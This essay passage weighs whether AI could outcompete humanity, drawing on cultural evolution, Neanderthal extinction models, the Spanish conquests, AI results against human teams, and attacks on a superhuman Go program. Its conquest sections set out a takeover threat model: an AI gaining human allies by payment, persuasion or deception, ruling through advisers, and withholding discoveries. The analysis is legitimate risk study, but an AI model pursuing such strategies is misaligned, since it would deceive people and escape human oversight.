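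Nobody has shown that such a threshold exists. Another reader objected that people who know how science works and try hard to apply that knowledge do not usually make dramatic leaps. Developers already use older models to select or write training text for newer ones, so AI may gradually learn to tell good sources from bad ones.

The suggestion is more convincing without the threshold. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes says that the data a scientist needs often already exist in published papers but nobody has analysed them properly, and that he regularly finds this in neuroscience. If there is a lot of such data, an AI could make discoveries from published papers before it needed to run its own experiments.

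Byrnes also thinks Pope describes only part of what makes culture powerful. People generate and pass on ideas, but they also select the true or useful ones and build on them without any fixed limit. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with paper and pens would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. A model that could only pass ideas on would stay close to the level of the culture it inherited, but one that could also select and build on them might far surpass it.

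### AI as a cultural technology

Some researchers believe that language models can only pass ideas on. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, regard them as a cultural technology like writing, print or libraries, which gives people easier access to what others have thought. They argue that imitation spreads knowledge, but that someone also has to discover new things by interacting with the world. Learning patterns in existing text does not by itself teach a system to do that.

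They tested the idea with a problem about tools. Participants had to draw a circle without a compass, for example, and could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot is the one that works. As a comparison, the researchers also asked which object went best with the compass. They tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models, with these results:

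| Participant | Chose the associated object when asked what went best | Chose the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

An earlier version of the paper, *Imitation versus Innovation*, also describes a machine that lit up when somebody put certain blocks on it. Even four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by playing with it. Language models given a description of what the children had seen struggled to draw the right conclusions.

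These results fitted the theory well in 2023, but they were weak evidence of a permanent limit. In the table, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 9% on finding a tool that would work, and its GPT-4 scored 76%. The paper's full title allows for such progress by describing what models cannot "(Yet)" do.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extend the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A language model summarises what huge numbers of people have written, much as a price summarises what huge numbers of buyers and sellers know. The researchers accepted that an artificial system could one day discover truths as humans do, but considered existing systems very far from it. Two of them, Farrell and Shalizi, restate the view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They say that developers train models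 to do well on average, which makes the models less reliable in rare or new situations.

The discoveries of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this view. AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which a library catalogue cannot do. GPT-5.4 Pro, working by itself, produced the first proof of a theorem in number theory, and the method also settled a revised form of a conjecture long central to the area. Human mathematicians also start from existing mathematics, so the AI's reliance on it is no objection. If Henrich and Muthukrishna are right that most human innovation comes from recombining ideas, a system that recombined them successfully would be innovating the way people usually do.

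A narrower version of the view, limited to models trained only on text, could still be true. Yiu and colleagues distinguished language models trained on existing text from AI that learns by acting and seeing the results. Newer models learn in both ways, since they also practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. The proofs therefore do not show that text alone would have been enough, though that matters little when judging systems whose training includes much more than text.

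Success in mathematics or Go may not extend to subjects where answers are hard to check. Byrnes adds that people make some progress even in military strategy, law and economics by judging whether an idea makes sense, and that their judgement can improve without a perfect test. Contests for power would involve many such judgements.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that, to take a full part in the cultural ratchet, a model would have to recognise that its solution was new, understand why it mattered and explain it to others. A proof partly meets this requirement, because others can follow it and reuse its method. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) treats language models both as products of cultural evolution and as new agents within it, which describes present AI better than "technology" alone. It predicts that AI will play a growing part in creating, spreading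 and selecting ideas.

### Advantage or parity

When an AI learns chemistry from a textbook, people still know as much chemistry as before, so inheriting human culture can at most bring AI level with humanity as a whole. It leaves AI somewhat behind where knowledge is tacit or built into equipment. Even so, this inheritance weakens the objection that AI would have to rebuild civilisation's knowledge before it could compete.

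But humanity's knowledge is spread across billions of separate heads, and one AI can hold a great deal of it. Suppose a million useful ideas are divided equally among 1,000 fields, and each specialist knows one field. Specialists working alone could then combine about 500 million pairs of ideas. A system that knew every field could combine about 500 billion pairs, a thousand times as many. Most pairs would be worthless, and somebody would have to find the good ones. People from different fields also talk to each other, so the real difference is smaller. Still, even Farrell and colleagues think that large models could reveal patterns across human knowledge that no single person could see.

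People can share in this advantage by asking the AI. Thinking of AI as a cultural technology is useful here, because a better library helps everyone who can use it. People would lose the benefit if the AI refused to help or misled them, or if its owner denied them access.

Human and AI knowledge may also diverge. People publish much of what they discover, and later models can learn from it. People learn what an AI discovers only if the AI or its owner reveals it, so an AI working against humans could keep learning from them while revealing little. Human organisations also keep secrets, as the Canadian laboratory did with its laser, and an AI would not automatically learn those. But if AI made most of the new discoveries, secrecy would favour AI.

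Inheriting human culture would therefore give AI something closer to an equal start than a lasting advantage. AI would begin near the level of civilisation's written knowledge, and could take the lead only by combining that knowledge better, adding to it faster or sharing less of what it found. Humans would begin with more of the practical know-how and nearly all of the equipment, but this would protect them less if AI could get both by paying or persuading the people who had them.

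## Contests in which the losing side also had culture

Apes had almost no accumulated culture when they met humans, so their fate does not show how well culture protects those who have it. Neanderthals passed tools and skills on to their children, and the Aztecs and Incas had empires of millions. All of them lost to newcomers, and the Spanish started with only a few hundred men. These contests are closer than the one with apes to a contest between AI and humanity, although the winners were humans with a culture of their own.

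### Chimpanzees and leopards

The comparison between humans and apes is a single example. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, adds chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees are cleverer, but they do not control what happens to leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. The writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area dominates the rest. Something other than cleverness must then have set humans apart, and several readers suggested cumulative culture.

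The comparison with leopards is still a limited test, because humans exceed chimpanzees in intelligence as well as culture. One reader proposed that intelligence becomes far more useful once an animal can make weapons better than other animals' natural ones. If so, chimpanzees may fall short of that level. Their example shows that being cleverer is not always enough, but not that a much larger lead in intelligence would also fail without culture.

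### How a small group could replace a larger one

Neanderthals reached Europe between 350,000 and 600,000 years ago, and modern humans about 45,000 years ago. According to Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016), the Neanderthals disappeared within about 5,000 years of modern humans' arrival, although the two had brains of essentially the same size.

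Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, asked whether a difference in culture could explain the Neanderthals' extinction even if they were as intelligent as modern humans. They began with the Lotka–Volterra model, which ecologists use for species that compete for the same resources. The usual version assumes that an area can support a fixed number of each species. Gilpin and colleagues made that number depend on culture, since people with better tools can get more food from the same land. They also assumed, like Henrich in his work on Tasmania, that larger populations produce more innovations. A population can therefore settle in either of two states, small with little culture or large with a lot.

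A later version is easier to follow because it counts skilled people instead of measuring a general level of culture. In Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, the Neanderthal population grows at the rate

*r* × (1 − (*N*₁ + *bN*₂) / *M*₁),

where:

- *r* is the fastest rate at which the population can grow;
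- *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of Neanderthals and modern humans in the area;
- *b* is how much one modern human reduces the resources left for Neanderthals, compared with one more Neanderthal;
- *M*₁ is the number of Neanderthals the area can support, which jumps to a higher value once enough of them are skilled.

The same equation applies to modern humans, with the roles reversed. Suppose an area supports 20 people of either species, or 50 if at least nine of them are skilled, and *b* is 0.5. Suppose some people forget the skill and others reinvent it, so that in the long run 30% of any population has it. The capacities of 20 and 50 come from the paper's simulations, and the other numbers are illustrative.

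1. Twenty Neanderthals live in the area. About six are skilled, which is too few for the higher capacity.
2. Ten modern humans arrive, all of them skilled, so the area can support 50 modern humans.
3. The modern humans grow at 60% of their fastest rate, since 1 − (10 + 10)/50 = 0.6. The figure for Neanderthals is 1 − (20 + 5)/20 = −0.25, so their numbers fall.
4. Once there are 50 modern humans, they take as much from the Neanderthals as 25 extra Neanderthals would. The area can support only 20, so the Neanderthals die out.

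The newcomers start with half as many people and no greater ability, but they win if they grow quickly enough. As the skilled share falls towards 30%, a group needs 30 people to keep nine skilled, so the newcomers must triple in number before too many forget their skills. If they fail, both species settle at about 13 people each. This is why Gilpin and colleagues found that replacement is more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes.

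The cultural advantage also has to be large enough. If skill raised the capacity only from 20 to 36, about three Neanderthals would survive beside 35 modern humans. Wakano and colleagues call this kind of result assimilation, because interbreeding would eventually absorb the few who remained. Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction* reports that in the 2016 model, the greater the cultural advantage, the smaller the group that could displace the Neanderthals.

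The later model predicts that modern humans spread across a continent in two waves. The first is sparse, has few skilled people and lives alongside Neanderthals. The second is denser and more skilled, and replaces the Neanderthals. Wakano and colleagues see a rough match in the archaeological record, where small stone blades become much more common at later sites. However, the earlier wave is apparently missing from western Europe, and some Neanderthals in France also made such blades.

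The model shows only that culture could have been enough. It assumes that modern humans had a cultural lead without explaining where the lead came from. It also leaves out interbreeding, which certainly happened, and any learning between the two species. Many archaeologists think modern humans had better technology, perhaps because they had better minds, while others see no substantial difference in technology or minds.

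### Other explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* divides the explanations into four groups, based on population size, environment, competition and interbreeding. More than one may be right. The paper proposes that repeated small migrations of modern humans diluted the Neanderthals' genes until no separate population remained.

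Neanderthals may also have been too few to last. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) modelled small populations subject to inbreeding, bad luck and Allee effects (disadvantages of being few, such as trouble finding a mate). They concluded that these factors might have been enough to wipe Neanderthals out, even if Neanderthals had matched modern humans in mind and culture and had never competed with them.

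Newer genetic evidence weakens the inbreeding part of this explanation. Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, reports that DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago showed almost no mating between close relatives. Late Neanderthals were genetically very similar across Europe, but *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* traces this largely to a population that spread from south-western France after about 65,000 years ago.

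Modern humans could have outlasted Neanderthals by chance, without any advantage in ability. The magazine *Archaeology* describes a model by Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman, who also worked on the culture model, in which migration continued and neither species was better adapted. In most runs, Neanderthals died out within 12,000 years of modern humans' arrival. But the model required one species to disappear, so it helps explain which one did, not why both could not survive. Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, argue that population size can never be a complete explanation, because competition and the environment affect how large a population is.

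Researchers who have simulated the climate disagree about its role in the extinction of other human species. The Scientist's *Climate Change Helped Drive Homo sapiens’ Cousins Extinct* covers a study that blamed global cooling, and quotes no consensus, since some experts considered the fossil record too unreliable to be certain. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* describes simulations in which only competition with modern humans could account for such a rapid disappearance.

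A study from the University of Cantabria in Spain reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. Sawczuk (2026) explains in *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* that Neanderthals in the study's simulations generally survived severe environmental change as long as the modern human population stayed small. Competition for food could be enough for modern humans to drive them out, without better technology or violence. Connections between groups made survival more likely when the environment changed, according to ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026).

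The recent simulations favour competition from a growing modern human population as the explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction, but they do not show whether culture caused that growth. The case is therefore evidence that some culture does not guarantee survival, but only weak evidence that the side with more culture wins. The extinction also took thousands of years, and no Neanderthal could have known it was happening.

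### A few hundred men against an empire

The Spanish conquests in the Americas were much faster. In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo used them to argue that an AI could take over the world without overwhelming superiority. He was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined. Besides Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, he discussed Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

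| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force at the start | About 500 men | 168 men | Usually about 1,000 men |
| Opponents | Aztec empire of several million people | Inca empire, which was larger | Several rich states, some with more cannon |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Some of the Inca generals | Yes, and crucial |
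| Epidemic | During the invasion | Already under way | None that mattered |
| Outcome | Capital fell in 1521 | Emperor captured in 1532, resistance over by 1572 | Plan completed by 1513 |

The figures are approximate. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a history textbook, gives Cortés 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, while Kokotajlo gives him 13 horses and a few cannon.

Cortés landed in 1519, gathered allies on the way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The city then rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses. They returned in 1521 with a far larger army of local people. Pizarro also began by seizing the Inca emperor, after promising that he came in peace.

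Kokotajlo accepts that steel, horses and guns helped, but he doubts that they were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would not have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country better. He suspects that the conquistadors' other advantage was experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for generations. The conquistadors knew when they could safely break a promise and how to turn local rivals against each other, while their opponents had never dealt with people like them.

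From this he concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region even if it starts with few resources, knows little about its opponents and quarrels internally. An AI would then need to be only about as far ahead of people in cunning and experience as Cortés was of the Aztecs. It also might not fight humans directly. People with AI advisers could defeat people without them, and the advisers could gradually become the real rulers.

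Kokotajlo said he was not a historian and called his explanation a guess. His thought experiment is also hard to judge, because nobody ever gave 500 Aztec enemies a full set of Spanish equipment. The gap in technology may have been larger than he allows. Neither American empire had steel, guns or horses, and neither had time to learn how foot soldiers could stop a cavalry charge.

### Allies, disease and unfinished conquests

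Historians have long disputed that a handful of Spaniards overthrew empires. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that the conquistadors were not exceptional men and that most of the people who fought on their side were not Spanish. Seizing a ruler and recruiting local allies were routine methods that Spaniards had developed in the Caribbean. Restall attributes the conquest more to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons than to any one commander's brilliance. He also rejects the idea that it was soon complete. One Maya kingdom, in what is now Guatemala, stayed independent until 1697.

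Some of this fits Kokotajlo's account. He too thinks it unlikely that so many conquistadors were brilliant commanders, and routine methods are a form of experience. He also says that local allies were essential. But when those allies are counted, the two sides in the final assault on Tenochtitlán may have been about equal in size. About 1,000 Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the attacking army, and Kokotajlo estimates that the defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The empire was defeated by a coalition, and the Spaniards ended up in power although they were its smallest member.

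Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán and contributed as much to the city's capture as Spanish arms and strategy did. Kokotajlo replies that the epidemic began only after Cortés had entered the capital and taken the emperor hostage. The disease killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and the defenders still fought very hard. Albuquerque succeeded without any epidemic.

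Kokotajlo also argues that disease would not change the main conclusion. If a force beat an opponent 10,000 times its size after an epidemic had removed 90% of the opponent's strength, it still beat one 1,000 times its size. One critic answered that a state that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, and so much more than 90% of its power. The empire in Mexico, at least, had not collapsed that far, since it could still field 80,000 warriors. Kokotajlo briefly limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but dropped the limit after reading three histories of the conquests.

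His answer to the objection about disease is fairly good for Mexico but weaker for Peru, where an epidemic and a civil war were under way when Pizarro arrived. Albuquerque's campaign shows that Europeans could win without help from disease, but he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and his ships gave him an advantage there.

The length of the conquest matters too, because people who survive the first shock can learn to fight back. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor within a year, but Spain needed another 40 years to end organised resistance. During that time Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. However, he failed to retake the capital and his followers' loyalty faded, so the long war gave the losers more chances but didn't change the result.

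### Why division helped the invaders

The people of Tlaxcala, a city that joined Cortés, had no reason to see themselves as on the same side as the Aztecs. They resented Aztec power, and the newcomers offered a chance to end it. The choice made sense for a city with a dangerous neighbour and only a few hundred strangers to worry about. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of their allies as well.

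Kokotajlo asks why local rulers did not instead use one group of Spaniards against another. The Spaniards were divided, since Cortés fought the men sent to arrest him and Pizarro's side later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo attributes their success partly to cunning and supposes that they were united "in the ways that mattered". Ships from Spain probably also helped, because they could replace Spanish losses, while epidemics kept reducing the number of potential rivals.

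One reader of the essay pointed out that people in Brazil and Africa sometimes played Europeans off against each other, and that a quick takeover was impossible where there was no central government. Cortés and Pizarro could each gain a great deal by capturing one ruler, because a whole empire was used to obeying him. Division is therefore dangerous mainly when rivals can recruit an outsider against each other. Many independent centres of power can also protect a society, because capturing one does not bring the rest under control.

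A large gap in technology does not always lead to conquest either. Japan was far behind the Western powers in weapons and industry in the 1850s, but it stayed independent. It had decades to copy what it needed, which the Aztecs did not, and it became a great power.

### Which conditions an AI would share

These cases show that a society with an accumulated culture can lose to a rival that starts out much smaller, especially when its own members help the rival. An AI would have some of the conquistadors' advantages but not others.

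| Condition | Conquistadors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A culture to draw on | Their own, with shipyards and gunsmiths at home | Largely humanity's at first, and few factories of its own |
| Knowledge of the opponent | Very little at first | Extensive, from what people have written |
| Opponents without relevant experience | Yes | Partly, since people build and study AI but have never fought one |
| Tools that opponents could not copy in time | Steel, horses and guns | Possibly, though people could use other AI systems |
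| Divided opponents | Yes | Yes, among states and companies |
| Allies among the opponents | Yes | Possible, through payment, persuasion or deception |
| Help from disease | Yes, in the Americas | Not by default |
| Reinforcements | Slow, by ship | Fast, if it has computers to run more copies |

An AI would probably need human allies even more than Cortés did. His men could fight from the day they landed, whereas an AI without robots can act on the physical world only through people and the machines they have connected to it. Conquerors in 1519 could also live off the land, but as another reader of Kokotajlo's essay noted, a modern army needs fuel and precisely made ammunition, which it cannot take from farms. An AI that fought its way to power would have to maintain those supplies or win without them.

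On the other hand, an AI's allies might not know they were helping a rival. The Tlaxcalans could see that the Spaniards were armed foreigners with aims of their own. A company or government that relied on an AI to get ahead of its competitors might see only a useful tool, and would have the same motive as Tlaxcala to accept the help.

Fast communication gives people today a defence that the Incas lacked. Pizarro arrived 11 years after the fall of Tenochtitlán and used the same trick as Cortés, apparently on people who had never heard of it. News of an AI's attempt to seize power in one country could reach every other government within hours, if somebody recognised what was happening.

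## How AI has fared against teams, research fields and people using AI

AI systems have competed with groups of people, and the results are more direct evidence than contests between human societies. AI has beaten teams at games and in exams, and in the autumn of 2026 it settled two questions that research fields had failed to answer. But in most of these contests the people had no AI of their own. A group with AI tools could be a much stronger opponent if its members used them well.

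### Champions and student teams

In May 2017, five Chinese professionals who had all won world titles played a game of Go together against AlphaGo. They could discuss every move but resigned after 254 moves. In the same week, AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

The ratings in Silver and colleagues' paper suggest that the gap was very wide, though a single game cannot measure it. They put the 2017 version of AlphaGo 1,119 points above the version that had beaten Lee Sedol a year earlier, which means the older program would be expected to win about one game in 630 against the newer one. If each of the five champions was about as strong as the older program, working together would have had to add more than a thousand points to their rating to make the game even. A gain that large was unlikely, because a team choosing a Go move tends to do only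 about as well as its best member.

Programming lets a team divide more of the work. At the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, 139 university teams of three had five hours to write programs that solved 12 problems. *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 and the best human team solved 11. Google's system solved ten, including one that no human team solved.

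The best human team solved every problem except one that no human team solved, so combining its solutions with those of the other 138 teams would not have raised its score. OpenAI's entry was itself a small team, in which GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions and the experimental model chose which ones to submit.

Pooling helped people more in mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest between eight human teams and OpenAI's o4-mini. That model was then the best at FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts competed in teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours for 23 questions, and could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI.

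| Contestant | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average human team | About 4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Best human team | 6 | 26% |
| All eight teams pooled | 8 | 35% |

The AI did slightly better than the average team, slightly worse than the best one and much worse than all the teams together. Every question it solved was also solved by at least one team. Comparing the AI with the pooled score favours people, because it allows them eight attempts at each question and the AI only one. The average slightly understates what people can do, since no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects. Epoch AI therefore puts a fair human score on these questions at 20% to 30%. People might also have done better with more time. The AI spent 5 to 20 minutes on each problem, whereas participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

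AI has since far exceeded these scores. The contest questions came from the benchmark's three lower tiers, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. It scored 88% on the harder fourth tier. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on that tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, so old and new scores are not strictly comparable. But even Epoch AI's most generous estimate from 2025, which pooled the teams and adjusted for difficulty, put the human score on the full benchmark at only 52%. A current model would very probably beat all eight teams together under the 2025 rules.

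### Two questions that had defeated whole fields

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. Those points determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

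*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checking the 17-million-line proof on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and two independently written checking programs found no errors. Five days after the announcement, some of Alpöge's colleagues, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

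Alpöge credits both himself and Claude in his account of the work, much of which appears in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the project towards a case that resembled that setting. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that it made dozens of suggestions that amazed him. Some of the later steps used a branch of number theory in which he has little expertise.

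The proof also drew heavily on earlier work. Its main argument derives from one the mathematician Stepanov used on a related problem, and the Lean version relies on many published theorems. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, six weeks before he and Claude finished. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a new partial result by extending mathematicians' existing ideas.

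This was therefore a win for an expert working with AI, rather than for AI alone, over a field that had tried for 167 years. Alessandro Maria Masullo had already drafted a separate proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though by his own account it still has problems. If he can repair it, human mathematicians were closer to success than the long wait suggests.

People gave much less help with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Cook (2026) introduces it in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* by asking how long it takes to find out whether an expression with *n* true-or-false variables can be made true. In the version called 3-SAT, the expression is a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. There are 2^*n* combinations of values, so trying them all soon becomes impossible as *n* grows.

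Researchers knew cleverer methods, but each still needed about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. The hypothesis, from around 2000, was that *c* could never fall to zero. An algorithm refutes it if its exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The square root of *n*, for example, is 10% of *n* when *n* is 100 but 0.1% when *n* is a million.

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had found such an algorithm, and Anthropic published another the next day. Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model discovered the central method with no human input. The model still built on earlier work, since the paper has 92 references. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

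The field's failure to find the answer is weaker evidence here than in the Riemann case, because many computer scientists used the hypothesis as an assumption in their own proofs, and fewer people try to disprove something they rely on. Still, nobody had found the answer in a quarter of a century, and then two companies' AI systems found it within weeks of each other.

Both problems were like Grace's example, where beating the best person is enough to beat everyone. The results fall short of Genewein and colleagues' bar for superintelligence, which covers virtually all tasks. P versus NP, a more famous question about computational difficulty, remains unsolved.

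A list of solved problems can also mislead if nobody counts the failures. Williams says that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026, but we can't tell from that number how many problems its AI tried. This doubt applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI more often than any other problem.

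A research field also has to understand its results well enough to build on them. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems, but it still depends on 13 statements it does not prove. Mathematicians know the theorem is true, but they may need much longer to absorb the ideas behind it.

### How researchers beat a superhuman Go program

A system can be far stronger than any human and still have a weakness that people can exploit. KataGo is a free Go program that plays well above the level of the best professionals. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played KataGo repeatedly, used a copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies, and learned what led to wins. After training, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

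The attacker was weak enough at ordinary Go that human amateurs could beat it. It won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

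Later defences did not solve the problem. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three of them and trained a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | Share of games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Many rounds in which attacker and defender both improved | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

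Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but none withstood new attackers. Most of the new attackers used a variation on the ring.

This is good evidence that a small group can beat a system that no member could outplay. But the group had a copy of its opponent to practise on, could lose as many games as it liked and faced a program that did not learn between games. AI developers also have copies of their own systems to practise on, and can look for weaknesses before releasing them. People facing an AI that had already escaped control might have only one attempt. The researchers also needed an AI to discover the trick, so their success supports the idea that an advanced AI would face people using AI, rather than people alone.

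### Is AI ever cleverer than people using AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend that idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue roughly as follows:

1. What matters is power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings.
2. Humans have gained power through knowledge and technology, with little change in their biology.
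3. AI is another technology that people can use.
4. AI is therefore not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with its help.

They admit that chess is an exception, because a person with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas. For tasks that do need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they argue that people can build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

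Grace similarly argues that the standard AI has to beat rises as people get better tools. An AI system that makes art would work much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 who had the new image generators. If people always have tools as capable as the AI they compete with, the AI may never gain an overwhelming lead at important tasks.

She also gives reasons why an independent AI might keep some advantage. People may have no equivalent tool, and an AI that carries out a whole project can fit each part to the final goal. Using one's own abilities is also easier than using a tool. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic will use it all day, while others won't bother to get out a calculator for small sums. She thinks this matters most for quick, minor tasks and in fast-moving situations, since anyone making a large financial decision has time to use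 a calculator.

The Riemann proof fits this view well, because a mathematician using AI found it, but the 3-SAT algorithm fits less well, because the model found the central method alone. Speed doesn't obviously explain either success, since mathematicians had had decades to work on the problems and were still missing ideas.

The comparison is also flawed if people can use any AI, because every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people using it, and AI can never outperform them by definition. Even people who only approved whatever the AI proposed would match its performance, although the AI would be making the decisions, which is what AI dominance means. People may also have weaker AI than the system they are compared with, since Anthropic's refutation came from an internal model that the public could not use.

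### Two predictions, on forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor offer two predictions to test their view. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe that much of the outcome in both areas is unpredictable and that people are already close to the best possible performance.

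Forecasters often use the Brier score to measure accuracy. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a probability *p* and somebody forecasts *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

No forecaster can reduce the first part. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster will score 0.21 on average, and somebody who says 60% will score 0.22. Even a far better AI could gain very little on questions like this. People disagree about how many important events are this uncertain, and how many only seem so because people have missed the relevant evidence.

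The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with superforecasters, people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. It asks about future events, so a model cannot have read the answers. In October 2025, the superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.081 after an adjustment for difficulty, and the best language model scored 0.101 (lower is better). By mid-2026, models had overtaken the typical member of the public but still trailed the superforecasters by about 20%. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in mid-2027.

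The prediction had therefore held until then, though perhaps not for much longer, and developers have since released much stronger models. Many of the institute's questions also concern economic and other data series, so they only partly test geopolitical forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor will be wrong only if AI takes a clear lead, not if it just draws level.

Neither superforecasters nor Claude expected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems. Williams reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days. One surprise cannot show who forecasts better, but it shows that both can badly misjudge the progress of AI.

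The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than humans in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. However, people lose nothing by changing their opinion in an online debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to earlier tests for this reason. They consider even giving up a £20 bonus to charity too small a sacrifice, because people often give to charity anyway.

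Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer to a proper test in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Participants took a quiz and could earn money for correct answers, while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude was more successful than the humans, whether arguing for a right or wrong answer, and people it misled earned less.

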